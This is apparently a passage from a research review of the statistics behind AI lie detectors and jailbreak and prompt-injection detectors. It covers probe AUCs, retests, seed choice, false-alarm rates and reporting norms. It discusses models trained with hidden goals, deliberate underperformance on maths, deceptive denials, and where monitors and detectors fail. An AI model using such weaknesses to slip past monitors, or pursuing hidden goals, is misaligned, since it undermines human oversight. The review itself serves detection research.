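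They then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to say whether a transcript contained a lie, using half of the lie types for training. AUC on those types rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On the held-out types it reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely above prompting the model without fine-tuning. The gap of at least 0.20 between trained and held-out types would exceed sampling error even if each test had only 50 lies and 50 honest answers.

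The result for new types of lie depends heavily on which types are tested. Training on one kind of claimed inability helped with another, but training on other lies hardly helped detect models that deliberately underperformed. The average covers about six unfamiliar types, so it could have been considerably different if the researchers had chosen others. Resampling the answers wouldn't capture that uncertainty, just as it couldn't have predicted the new kinds of lie in Aletheia's Quest.

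The revised labels also need checking. GPT-5 agreed with one person's labels on 53 of 65 examples (82%, with a 95% interval of about 70% to 89%). The sample did not include the kind of sycophancy that had the most revised labels.

If more than about 5% of the labels were wrong at random, no detector could reach a measured AUC of 0.95 on balanced data. So if the human was usually right, many of the remaining label errors must follow a pattern, which the detectors may have learned. Learning it would raise their scores on familiar types without making them better at recognising lies.

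Fine-tuning may also be the wrong approach for large models. Simply asking Qwen3-235B whether a transcript contained a lie gave an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99. That left almost no room for a fine-tuned detector to improve, and experiments on that model were inconclusive.

### The case that reliable labels are lacking

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the labelling problem goes deeper than careless annotation. Chughtai had also worked on the original Apollo probe. Their argument concerns strategic deception, which means systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something:

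1. To find out whether a detector works, researchers need examples that they can confidently label as strategically deceptive or honest.
2. Whether a response is strategically deceptive depends on what the model believes and wants, as well as on what it writes.
3. The same response can come from a reflex, from playing a character, or from a belief that the prompt has changed.
4. Ruling out these explanations requires evidence about beliefs and goals, which is hard to get for language models.
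5. Researchers therefore lack the examples they need, and good scores on existing tests do not show that a detector would catch strategic deception.

Most of the evidence supports the third premise. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably following a trigger, not trying to make Alice believe anything. Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared to role-play when Smith and colleagues gave it a scenario from a popular honesty benchmark in which a secret service agent hides a security breach from the president. Gemini denied the breach, but it also described the agent's posture and steady voice, as if writing fiction.

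To show that a prompt can change a model's beliefs, researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model. Gemini was very hard to talk out of this. In the honesty benchmark's scenarios, by contrast, it nearly always dropped its character when told that it could stop role-playing. A detector that did not flag Gemini's claim to be Qwen might be right, since Gemini may have believed it, even though a simple labelling rule would count the claim as a lie.

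In an early version of one *Liars' Bench* dataset, a user asked for a single-letter answer and said that a correct one would help build a bioweapon. Gemma 3 often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. Because it disclosed this, it was hardly trying to deceive the user. The dataset has since changed, and other models may have responded differently.

For the fourth premise, Smith and colleagues compare language models with animals. Biologists can assume that an animal wants food or safety and infer its beliefs from what it does. A model's goals are uncertain, its apparent beliefs shift with the prompt, and in an ordinary conversation it takes no actions that could contradict its words.

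They consider five workarounds, and later studies have tried several of them:

| Workaround | Remaining problem | Later attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Detect statements that the model believes are false, whatever its intention | Researchers still have to establish the belief | *Telling FIBS* trains on statements that contradict something earlier in the transcript |
| Take labels from the chain of thought | This misses deception that the model doesn't write out, and a detector may only learn to spot the written intention | Cooney and colleagues verify beliefs this way, which favours their judge |
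| Fine-tune a known belief into the model | Researchers have to check that the model really adopted it | Cooney and colleagues test the belief indirectly on new tasks |
| Study agents whose actions reveal more than their words | Natural behaviour has more possible explanations, and strategic cases may not occur | *Telling FIBS* tests agents, but instructs them to pursue hidden tasks |
| Hope that detectors trained on simple lies will catch strategic ones | Nobody can test this without strategic examples | None can settle it yet |

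The second workaround is circular, as Cooney and colleagues acknowledge. Proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is a form of lie detection, so the test can contain only lies that some method can already detect.

One reply is to reject the first premise for some uses. Cooney and colleagues distinguish a strong hope, that a detector could support confident claims about a model's beliefs, from a weak hope, that it could be one useful tool in an audit. The weak hope only requires the detector to give higher scores when the model misbehaves, and researchers can label misbehaviour without knowing what the model believes. Smith and colleagues also think that detecting specific bad behaviours may be easier. This reply works for an audit tool, but it requires dropping the claim that a high score means the model is lying.

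The argument is therefore a reason to interpret a gain narrowly, not to doubt that it exists. An AUC of 0.91 on requested lies is good evidence that a detector can identify requested lies. It is an open question how well the detector would work on a model with plans of its own, and Smith and colleagues don't claim that such detectors would fail.

### The positive results and their intervals

*Telling FIBS*, from October 2026, offers the strongest evidence of progress. It trains probes on 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a false statement that the transcript or common knowledge contradicts. This largely avoids guessing what a model believes. The paper estimates that 0.74% of the labels are wrong, but this estimate relies on another language model's verdicts.

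They tested the probes on seven of the models from Cooney and colleagues and one of their own, Bird Labs, which secretly promotes a fictional cloud company. Each model denied having its own hidden goal, which was a lie, and denied having other goals, which was honest. The baseline, self-report, needs no training. It asks the model whether it responded truthfully and compares the probabilities of the two possible replies. These are the AUCs with their 95% intervals for the axial probe, a small neural network that reads six layers:

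| Hidden behaviour | Axial probe | Self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids harm to animals | 0.94 (0.90–0.96) | 0.92 (0.87–0.95) |
| Flatters one company's researchers | 0.91 (0.87–0.95) | 0.85 (0.79–0.90) |
| Invents citations | 0.91 (0.87–0.95) | 0.86 (0.81–0.92) |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 (0.85–0.95) | 0.91 (0.86–0.94) |
| Fails maths questions on purpose | 0.63 (0.54–0.71) | 0.72 (0.65–0.78) |
| Assumes the user is female | 0.81 (0.73–0.87) | 0.97 (0.95–0.99) |
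| Assumes the user is male | 0.83 (0.78–0.88) | 0.96 (0.93–0.98) |
| Promotes Bird Labs | 1.00 (0.99–1.00) | 0.99 (0.98–1.00) |

The intervals come from resampling whole questions, and they all exclude 0.5, so the probe does better than chance on every model. But it doesn't clearly beat the untrained baseline. Both have a median AUC of 0.91, and self-report scores much higher on the two gender models.

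In a separate comparison, the axial probe had a median AUC of 0.94, against 0.75 for DYL. The two probes differed in training data, architecture, questions and honest examples, and the DYL results also covered a second base model. Linear probes trained on the new data had medians between 0.74 and 0.86, depending on the layer. At the best layer, the new architecture accounts for about 0.09 of the 0.19 gap, but the comparison does not separate the other causes.

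The Bird Labs model is a useful control because it has its hidden goal only when the system prompt describes the user as a business customer. For free users it behaves normally, and the AUC drops from 0.997 to 0.745. Most of the signal therefore depends on the goal being active. But 0.745 is still well above chance (0.5), so some of the signal may come from the model reacting to a topic that featured heavily in its training.

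The maths model is harder to interpret. The paper suggests that the model may not believe it has a hidden goal until it sees an example of its own behaviour, and providing one raises the probe's AUC from 0.63 to 0.93. But a more powerful method for reading activations scored 0.80 without an example. Its lead over the probe has an interval from 0.11 to 0.25, so the activations evidently contained information that the probe missed.

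Some of the other intervals in *Telling FIBS* are too narrow. On false answers to politically sensitive questions, every probe scored at least 0.98 on all but the smallest model. But the intervals for these scores were computed by resampling individual answers, and each model's honest answers came from only 2 to 22 questions. *Telling FIBS* acknowledges that this understates the variation between questions.

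The headline result concerns agents that carry out a hidden task while doing ordinary work. Across 14 scenarios, the strongest probe had an AUC of 0.987 and the strongest text monitor 0.977, a lead of 0.010. If each of the 700 runs counted as one example, a lead would have to be about 0.010 to be significant at a correlation of 0.5, or about 0.007 at 0.8. The observed lead is therefore borderline, and this estimate doesn't account for picking the best of four kinds of probe. Each final probe also came from a single training seed.

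On a second set of agent tasks, the probe's AUC was only 0.004 higher than the monitor's (0.980 against 0.976). Its lead was much larger at an FPR of 1%, with a TPR of 73% against 35%. The researchers add a question to the transcript before scoring each step, and they compared three such questions on the same runs they used for the results. The one they chose raised the probes' AUCs on this agent by 0.03 to 0.06 over the question used in the 14 scenarios. With that other question, the probe would probably have had a lower AUC than the monitor.

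## Which gains in jailbreak detection hold up?

Jailbreak detectors usually rank known attacks above ordinary prompts, and this result has held up in retests. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (2025) paired 417 harmful prompts with harmless ones on the same topics and found that detectors could reliably catch most attacks. Claims that one detector beats another are less well supported, and so are claims about how many attacks a detector catches at a low false alarm rate. All these tests use fixed sets of attacks, so they don't measure how well detectors resist attackers who adapt to them.

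### A published lead and a retest

*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduced a detector called MTK, which compares each new prompt with a reference bank of 800 harmless and 800 malicious prompts. At every layer of the language model, MTK ranks all 1,600 by how close their activations are to those of the new prompt, then averages the ranks of the ten nearest harmless prompts. The average is 5.5 if no malicious prompt ranks ahead of any of them, and it rises with each one that does.

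An isolation forest, which detects outliers, then scores the sequence of averages across the layers. It learns only from harmless prompts, so it flags any unusual sequence, even one that stays unusually close to the harmless references.

MTK had a higher mean AUC over ten families of attack than all seven baselines on each of four open models. Tehabsim and colleagues later tested it on the same models with twelve families, alongside three other detectors that read the model's internals:

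- GradSafe compares the gradients a prompt produces, meaning the changes it would make to the model's weights in training, with those of known unsafe prompts.
- HiddenDetect measures how closely the activations resemble those of a refusal.
- A linear probe learns from the same 1,600 prompts as MTK.

They also included a perplexity baseline, which flags prompts with improbable wording. The retest did not include SelfDefend, a text-only judge in the table.

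| Model | MTK, original paper | Best rival, original paper | Lead | MTK, retest | Best rival, retest | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.940 | SelfDefend, 0.848 | +0.092 | 0.935 | Linear probe, 0.950 | −0.015 |
| Llama-3 | 0.944 | SelfDefend, 0.837 | +0.107 | 0.962 | GradSafe, 0.947 | +0.015 |
| Mistral | 0.953 | SelfDefend, 0.848 | +0.105 | 0.943 | Linear probe, 0.881 | +0.062 |
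| Vicuna | 0.923 | HiddenDetect, 0.895 | +0.028 | 0.912 | HiddenDetect, 0.930 | −0.018 |

All four original leads exceed sampling error. Most families in the retest had 500 attacks, tested against 500 harmless prompts. For a single family of that size, a lead on Vicuna would have to reach 0.019 to exceed sampling error if the two AUCs have a correlation of 0.5, or 0.027 if they are uncorrelated. Averaging over ten families should lower these thresholds.

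That calculation covers new prompts from the same ten families. A test of whether MTK would also lead on other kinds of attack has to treat each family as a single observation. On Vicuna, MTK's lead over HiddenDetect ranged from −0.033 to +0.096 across the families, and a paired t-test on the ten differences gives p = 0.051. MTK's lead over SelfDefend on Llama-2 is significant at the 0.05 level on the same test (p = 0.03).

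MTK lost two of its four leads in the retest. It now trails in those two comparisons, but the gaps are about as large as sampling error, so they don't show that MTK is worse than its rivals. GradSafe's score changed the most, rising from 0.813 to 0.937 on Llama-2. Differences in the harmless test prompts may partly explain this change. Zhang and colleagues included prompts from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that sound dangerous, while the retest measured false alarms on real users' prompts.

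OR-Bench also supplied 200 of the harmless prompts in MTK's reference bank. AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, supplied malicious prompts for the bank and the requests inside the test attacks. The paper says that the bank and the test data come from different datasets, but it lists OR-Bench and AdvBench as sources for both. This overlap may have helped MTK, even if the bank and the test data share no prompts.

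### The seeds in MTK's code

MTK's code comes with a different random seed for each language model. The seed determines the prompts in the reference bank, the attacks in the test, and the structure of the isolation forest. Tehabsim and colleagues reran the evaluation with seeds 0 to 49, adding the shipped seed where it fell outside that range. The shipped seed ranked first by mean AUC on Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna, and second on Llama-2.

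A randomly chosen seed would rank first about one time in 50. The chance that four random seeds would all rank first, or that three would rank first and the other second, is

5 / (50 × 51 × 50 × 51) ≈ 1 in 1.3 million

This makes chance a poor explanation, but the ranks don't show how the seeds were chosen, and Tehabsim and colleagues draw no conclusion about that.

A high rank doesn't necessarily mean a large advantage. Tehabsim and colleagues plot the mean AUCs but don't give a number for the gap between the shipped seed and the median one, and they describe the variation in mean AUC as relatively small. They give a median result for only one attack family, SAA. At a threshold set for 5% FPR, MTK caught every SAA prompt on Mistral with the shipped seed, but only 30.3% with the median seed.

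Some of the advantage could come from an easier sample of attacks, and that part wouldn't help anyone who deploys the detector. To isolate the effect of the reference bank, the researchers redrew the bank while keeping the test prompts and the forest fixed. The true positive rate on SAA with Mistral still ranged from 0% to 100%. For most families, however, they could not show that the bank mattered more than the choice of test prompts.

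Readers could not have learned this from the original paper's error bars, which come from three runs and mostly round to 0.000. Drawing a new sample of 500 attacks and 500 harmless prompts would typically change an AUC of 0.94 by about 0.008, so the three runs must have used nearly all the same test prompts.

The retest used the shipped seeds, so its figures for MTK are probably a little better than most users would get.

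### A high AUC with few attacks caught

No internal detector in the retest caught more than 41.6% of attacks, averaged over the twelve families, when its threshold was set for 1% FPR. The highest mean AUC was 0.962. These two figures belong to different detectors:

| Detector | Llama-2, mean AUC | Llama-2, mean TPR at 1% FPR | Llama-3, mean AUC | Llama-3, mean TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
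| MTK | 0.935 | 12.5% | 0.962 | 17.4% |
| GradSafe | 0.937 | 22.0% | 0.947 | 20.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 0.893 | 7.9% | 0.591 | 1.2% |
| Linear probe | 0.950 | 36.3% | 0.938 | 41.6% |
| Perplexity | 0.574 | 17.1% | 0.595 | 16.0% |

On Llama-2, perplexity caught more attacks than MTK at this threshold, although its AUC was barely better than guessing. It caught all the SAA prompts, which have improbable wording, but missed most fluent attacks. The linear probe, the simplest of the four internal detectors, caught more attacks than MTK on three of the four models. Tehabsim and colleagues warn against using the results to rank the detectors, because they had to adapt HiddenDetect and, for three models, GradSafe.

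A small change in FPR can determine whether a detector catches all of a family of attacks or none of it. Suppose every attack in a family gets the same score, and 5.8% of harmless prompts score higher. The AUC is 1 − 0.058 = 0.942. At 5% FPR, the threshold lies above the attacks' score, so the detector catches none of them, but at 6% FPR it catches them all.

MTK's results for SAA on Llama-2 come close to this. The AUC was 0.942, and the TPR rose from 11.4% to 100% when the measured FPR went from 5.4% to 7.6%. Neither the AUC nor the TPR at 5% FPR shows on its own that the detector missed most attacks at 5% but caught them all at a slightly higher FPR.

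TPR at a strict threshold is noisy too. Tehabsim and colleagues set the 1% threshold on about 1,000 real users' prompts, so only ten prompts scored above it. A threshold set on a different 1,000 prompts could easily have had a true FPR anywhere from 0.5% to 1.7%. The mean TPRs also give a family of 19 attacks the same weight as a family of 500. These problems make detectors harder to compare, but they are too small to explain the difference between a mean TPR of 17% and one of 90%.

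All four language models date from 2023 or 2024 and have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not apply to current models.

### One malicious prompt in a thousand

The number of false alarms depends on how rare attacks are. If a share π of prompts is malicious, the share of flagged prompts that are really attacks is

π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR)

Suppose a chatbot receives a million prompts, of which one in 1,000 is malicious. That makes 1,000 attacks and 999,000 harmless prompts. If the detectors did as well on this traffic as in the retest, they would give these results:

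| Detector | TPR | FPR | Attacks caught | False alarms | Flags that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, Llama-3 | 41.6% | 1% | 416 | 9,990 | 4.0% |
| MTK, Llama-3 | 17.4% | 1% | 174 | 9,990 | 1.7% |
| MTK, Llama-3 | 74.2% | 5% | 742 | 49,950 | 1.5% |

Even with the best of these detectors, 24 of every 25 flags would be false alarms. Half of the linear probe's flags would be real attacks only if its FPR fell to about 0.04% with no loss of TPR. The retest used 500 harmless prompts, but confirming an FPR that low with 95% confidence would take about 7,500 with no false alarms.

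The 9,990 false alarms might be acceptable if each one only sent the prompt to a slower, more accurate check, but they would be intolerable if each one blocked a user.

### Thresholds set on the wrong prompts

A threshold keeps its false positive rate (FPR) only if future harmless prompts resemble the ones used to set it. Tehabsim and colleagues used 200 prompts from Dolly, a collection of tidy instructions written for training language models, to set thresholds for a 5% FPR. On real users' prompts from the ToxicChat dataset, MTK's FPR was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model.

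With only 200 prompts to set the threshold, chance could raise the false positive rate to about 9%, but not to 27%. The other detectors also exceeded 5% in nearly every case. Dolly was an especially poor choice for setting MTK's threshold because MTK's reference bank contains 300 other Dolly prompts. Prompts that resemble the bank get low scores, which lowers the threshold.

The low Dolly threshold also made MTK look better at catching attacks. On Llama-2, its mean TPR was 96.5%, but its FPR on ToxicChat was 23.6%, which would mean about 236,000 false alarms in the million-prompt example. When the researchers set the threshold on real users' prompts instead, the FPR fell to 5.4% and the mean TPR to 57.0%.

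Detectors can also fail when the kind of attack changes. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) tested three published detectors of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model has to process. Biswas set each detector's threshold for 1% FPR on one benchmark and left it unchanged for other kinds of attack. The share of attacks missed ranged from 1% to 97%. The thresholds are noisy, because only about four of the 399 harmless prompts used to set each one scored above it, but that noise can't explain such a wide range.

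Commercial detectors also offer users no threshold with a guaranteed false-alarm rate, as Punjabi notes in *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests*.

### Changing the reference prompts

For detectors with a reference bank, its contents also decide which attacks they catch. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's 800 malicious references with prompts resembling SAA, then reset the threshold. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary malicious prompts. These are the mean TPRs over three banks, at 5% FPR:

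| Model | Attacks | Original bank | Ordinary replacements | SAA-like replacements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | SAA | 0.2% | 0.2% | 100% |
| Llama-3 | Other eleven families | 78.5% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | SAA | 43.8% | 35.7% | 32.4% |
| Mistral | Other eleven families | 47.2% | 41.7% | 9.5% |

On Llama-3, the change helped MTK detect one type of attack it had been missing but made it somewhat worse at detecting others. On Mistral, it made MTK worse at detecting nearly all attacks. A gain on one attack family may therefore come from the choice of references rather than a better method, and detection may get worse on families that a paper doesn't test.

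Small flaws in the bank can affect a detector's AUC. Three entries in the bank for Llama-2 contained stray formatting, and they often ranked close to SAA prompts. Across 50 random banks, MTK's AUC on SAA rose with the number of entries containing stray formatting (rank correlation 0.83).

### Leaving out a whole dataset

Many detector papers mix prompts from several datasets and then split the mixture into training and test sets, so the detector trains on other prompts from every dataset it is tested on. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) compares this practice with leave-one-dataset-out testing, which trains a detector on all the datasets but one, scores it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. Fomin works at Zenity, a company that sells security software for AI agents.

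He trained linear probes on 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets of jailbreaks, prompt injections, harmful requests and harmless text. The ordinary test was cross-validation on the mixture, in five parts. AUC fell on all four language models when he left out whole datasets:

| Language model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, leave-one-dataset-out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
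| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

With this many prompts, sampling error is negligible. The reported interval for the 0.912 figure is 0.911 to 0.915, but it reflects only the variation from drawing new prompts from the same datasets. Other datasets could give a quite different figure.

A probe can score well in cross-validation by learning which dataset a prompt came from. After Fomin merged two similar datasets, six of the remaining 17 contained only attacks and five contained only harmless prompts. One of the harmless datasets consists of e-mails from the energy company Enron. A probe that learns to treat business e-mail as harmless will classify every Enron message in the test data correctly, but it will tend to miss a malicious instruction inside a business e-mail from another source.

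The activations contain enough information for this shortcut. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset from the same activations 89.1% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. This doesn't prove that the probe uses the shortcut. In a version of the probe built on more interpretable features, Fomin found 14 important features that depended on particular datasets, but removing them changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, so he doesn't claim that they cause the gap.

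Better evidence comes from datasets that contain both attacks and non-attacks, because a probe can't classify their prompts just by recognising the dataset. On one such dataset, half of which is attacks, the probe classified 94.5% of test prompts correctly when its training data included other prompts from that dataset, but only 69.1% when the whole dataset was left out of training. On another mixed dataset, the figures were 97.9% and 96.7%. The probe had evidently learned something general about attacks, but it carried over much better to the second dataset than to the first.

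### Is the stricter test fair?

Cross-validation estimates how well a detector will do on new prompts from familiar sources, which is what matters to a company that keeps labelling its own traffic and retraining. Leave-one-dataset-out testing estimates how well it will do on an unfamiliar source, but leaving out a dataset can also remove the only examples of a kind of attack. Fomin's two merged datasets, for example, supply all the attempts to extract a secret password. If accuracy falls when they are left out, the fall reflects both unfamiliar wording and an unfamiliar task, so it can't all be attributed to shortcuts.

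Another objection concerns the way Fomin calculated the AUC. He pooled the scores from all the left-out datasets, but a different probe had scored each one, and their scales may not match. Suppose two probes each rank their own dataset perfectly:

| Left-out dataset | Scores of attacks | Scores of harmless prompts | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.6, 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Second | 0.4, 0.3 | 0.2, 0.1 | 1.00 |
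| Both pooled | 0.9, 0.8, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.6, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.75 |

The pooled AUC falls to 0.75 because the second probe's attacks score lower than the first probe's harmless prompts. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024) shows that pooling can push AUC below 0.5 even on random data. Leaving out a positive example makes positives slightly rarer in the training set, so the model scores that example slightly lower, and leaving out a negative example slightly raises its score for the same reason. Fomin weighted the two classes equally in training, which should remove most of this effect, but not every difference in scale.

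His probes did differ in scale, as the best threshold for a left-out dataset ranged from 0.01 to 0.73. For the probe built on interpretable features, the pooled AUC was 0.838, and the average of the separate AUCs on mixed datasets was 0.867. The difference of 0.029 is only a rough guide to how much pooling lowers the AUC, because the settings differed slightly and the pooled figure covers more datasets.

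Pooling probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because AUC ranged from 0.655 to 0.994 even within single mixed datasets, where one probe supplies all the scores. The pooled figure also has some practical meaning, since shifting score scales would hurt an operator who uses one threshold for all traffic.

Fomin also compares his probe with other companies' products, and these comparisons call for more care because his employer has an interest in the result. He states that the probe detects more prompt injections hidden in outside text at equal FPRs. This is true against Meta's Llama Guard at 3% FPR, where the probe's TPR is 60.4% and Llama Guard's is 27.4%, but at 0.4% FPR his table shows a TPR of 20.5% for the probe and 37.3% for Meta's Prompt Guard 2. The test was harder for the probe in one respect, because it wasn't trained on the dataset, while Prompt Guard's training data may have included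 similar prompts.

### Harmless prompts about security

A detector can also flag many more harmless prompts when they come from a new source. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) fine-tuned a text classifier to detect prompt injection, using five seeds. On the ordinary test set, it had a mean AUC of 0.998 and flagged 1.2% of harmless prompts. But it flagged 31.4% of 872 harmless prompts, taken from public collections, that mention subjects such as security or system instructions.

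The standard deviation across seeds was 5.3 points and the sampling error from 872 prompts is about 1.6 points, both far too small to explain the rise. Two other detectors trained on the same data flagged 46% of these prompts.

Changing the threshold didn't solve the problem. Shire and Kim found no threshold, for any detector or seed, that kept F1 at 0.95 or higher on the ordinary test while flagging at most 10% of the security-related prompts. With one seed, the classifier was confidently wrong about roughly a third of a larger set of such prompts, giving them scores of 0.9 or more.

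The thresholds that worked best on the validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904 across the five seeds. Because few scores lie between these extremes, even thresholds this far apart can produce similar decisions.

Adding harmless security prompts to the training data helped only with similar prompts. It nearly eliminated false alarms on examples the researchers had written, but not on examples from public collections. If they had tested only on their own examples, the problem would have looked solved.

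These prompts are a stress test and don't represent normal traffic. If they made up 1% of a chatbot's harmless prompts and the rest resembled the ordinary test set, the overall false positive rate would rise only from 1.2% to about 1.5%. For a company whose customers ask mostly about security, the rate could approach 31%.

### Nine months of new jailbreaks

Attacks also change over time. For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. They fine-tuned a detector on the first month's data and left it unchanged. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

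The speed of this decline depends partly on a simulation. Most of the jailbreaks came from a website where users voted for the ones that worked. The researchers drew ten for each day, favouring those with many or fast-rising votes, and treated each as new on the day its votes peaked. Real users may have adopted them sooner or more gradually.

Piet and colleagues then retrained the detector every week on its own predictions, without new human labels. They ran each version with ten seeds:

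| Detector | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the first month only | 98.0% ± 2.0 | 95.8% ± 2.0 |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 99.8% ± 0.04 | 99.7% ± 0.06 |

If the reported margins give 95% intervals, the 1.8-point gain at 1% FPR has an interval from −0.2 to 3.8, so it could be due to training variance. The 3.9-point gain at 0.1% FPR has an interval from 1.9 to 5.9, which excludes zero.

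Those intervals leave out sampling error. If all 3,900 jailbreaks were independent, a TPR of 98% would have a margin of about 0.4 points either way. But 3,000 of them combine 76 templates with different harmful requests, at about 40 prompts per template. If detection results for prompts with the same template have a correlation of 0.5, the margin grows to about 1.7 points. Adding this sampling error makes the gain at 1% FPR even less certain, while the gain at 0.1% FPR probably still exceeds the combined error. Resampling whole templates would show whether each gain does.

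The gain from retraining also depends on having enough labelled data at the start and on attacks changing slowly. When the detector began with one week of labelled data instead of a month, retraining on its own labels gave a TPR of 97.5% at 1% FPR, slightly worse than not retraining. Even the detector that started with a full month did poorly on unfamiliar attacks, catching only 9% and 12% of two automated kinds that were missing from the dataset.

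## What should a paper report before claiming a better detector?

A paper that claims a better detector should report how precisely it measured the gain, whether the gain recurs after retraining, and how much tuning each method received. Few papers on language models report even the precision. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 conference papers that introduced benchmarks for language models and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

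The figure is approximate because two reviewers independently assessed 46 of the papers and their average agreement across all questions was only moderate (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). As *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out, a difference reported without a statistical test may still be real.

Bean and colleagues did not count detector papers separately, so we can't infer from their figure how common error bars are in detector papers. Some recent ones do report them. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives bootstrap intervals and results from several seeds. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) pairs the responses to each item, uses an exact McNemar test for changes in deception rates, and gives Wilson intervals for some proportions.

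A confidence interval can still fail to account for a step that inflated the score. An appendix to *OpenHalDet* reports an AUC of 0.595 for one detector on TruthfulQA, with an interval from 0.512 to 0.669. It also confirms that Li and colleagues chose the sign of each score on the full test set. With an interval this wide, a detector that guessed at random would average an AUC of about 0.53 after that choice. The bootstrap kept the chosen sign fixed, so the interval doesn't account for this inflation.

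### Where the guidance conflicts

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends standard errors based on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent scores is roughly normally distributed. To compare two models, Miller takes the difference between their scores on each question and calculates the standard error of the average difference. Under plausible assumptions, detecting a gain of 3 percentage points with 80% power takes about 970 questions.

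Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the normal approximation fails on small test sets. If a model gets all 20 questions right, for example, the estimated standard error is zero. They simulated thousands of test sets with known true accuracies. With 100 questions, the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also fell short, while Wilson's interval and Bayesian intervals came close to 95%.

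The Bayesian intervals had an advantage in this test because the simulation drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the Bayesian method assumed. When Bowyer and colleagues changed that distribution, the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the normal ones.

At 100 questions, the disputed intervals miss the true value 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. Ignoring clustering can cause a larger error. On one reading benchmark with many questions per passage, correcting for clustering tripled Miller's standard error. But Bowyer and colleagues found that this correction is unreliable on small test sets, so it may not be enough for a jailbreak test built from a handful of templates.

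The main simulations covered accuracy and F1, not AUC. For an AUC near 0.85 with 200 examples of each class, DeLong's test or the paired bootstrap should be good enough. Neither is reliable with five positives or an AUC close to 1.

Researchers also have to decide whether an interval should describe accuracy on a fixed set of questions or on all similar questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws this distinction. Two models can differ significantly on the fixed set but not on all similar questions. A claim to have a better detector is about all similar questions, so the interval has to include the error from sampling questions.

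Keller and colleagues estimate accuracy with mixed models, which treat each question's difficulty as random. The mixed models require extra assumptions but gave narrower intervals in tests on 22 language models. Neither kind of accuracy measures how well a detector would work on a new dataset with a different kind of lie or attack.

Sources also conflict on whether researchers may change their plans. *When we can trust computers (and when we can't)* describes pre-registration as writing down the hypothesis and the analysis before collecting the data. But *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of governments called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, allows evaluators to revise prompts and scoring rules between runs if they document each change and its effect. Detector researchers can follow both approaches by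 revising freely on development data and registering the plan for one final test.

### Guidance written for other purposes

In *REFORMS*, Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues (2023) offer a 32-item checklist that covers tuning, baselines, leakage from test data into training, and uncertainty. They wrote it for scientists who use machine learning to answer a scientific question. They explicitly exclude papers that develop new methods, although they expect parts of the checklist to help there too. Many detector papers both introduce a method, such as a new probe, and make a scientific claim, such as that the probe shows when a model is lying.

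The government guidance is mostly about evaluating models rather than comparing detectors. The International Network deals mainly with tests of what models can do and leaves out adversarial testing of safeguards. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST's January 2026 announcement of a draft guide, is about evaluating language models and agents.

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) lists seven properties that a hallucination benchmark should have: naturally occurring hallucinations, test labels checked by people, long source documents, training labels with realistic errors, several types of hallucination, several language models and several subject areas. None of 23 earlier benchmarks had all seven. This is weaker evidence against those benchmarks than it seems, because Chen and colleagues chose the list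 themselves and built a new benchmark, TRIVIA+, to satisfy it.

The evidence for using natural hallucinations is strong. A fine-tuned detector had an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval, where a model had written false answers on request, but only 0.671 and 0.663 on two benchmarks of natural hallucinations. The case for using realistic errors in training labels is weaker. The paper's introduction reports that realistic errors, unlike random ones, significantly hinder detection, but its results section finds no significant difference, and random errors produced the lowest F1.

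### Nine things to report

Each norm below would catch a failure described in an earlier section. Norms marked "proposed here" in the last column go beyond the guidance named beside that label.

| What to report | Failure it would catch | Who already recommends it |
|---|---|---|
| A paired interval for the gain | A lead within sampling error, like PALE's on TruthfulQA | Miller |
| Results over repeated splits and reference sets | An unusually favourable seed, like those in MTK's code | Bouthillier and colleagues for splits; proposed here for reference sets |
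| The tuning of every method, with equal budgets | A new method that beats an untuned baseline | Kapoor and colleagues for disclosure; proposed here for equal budgets |
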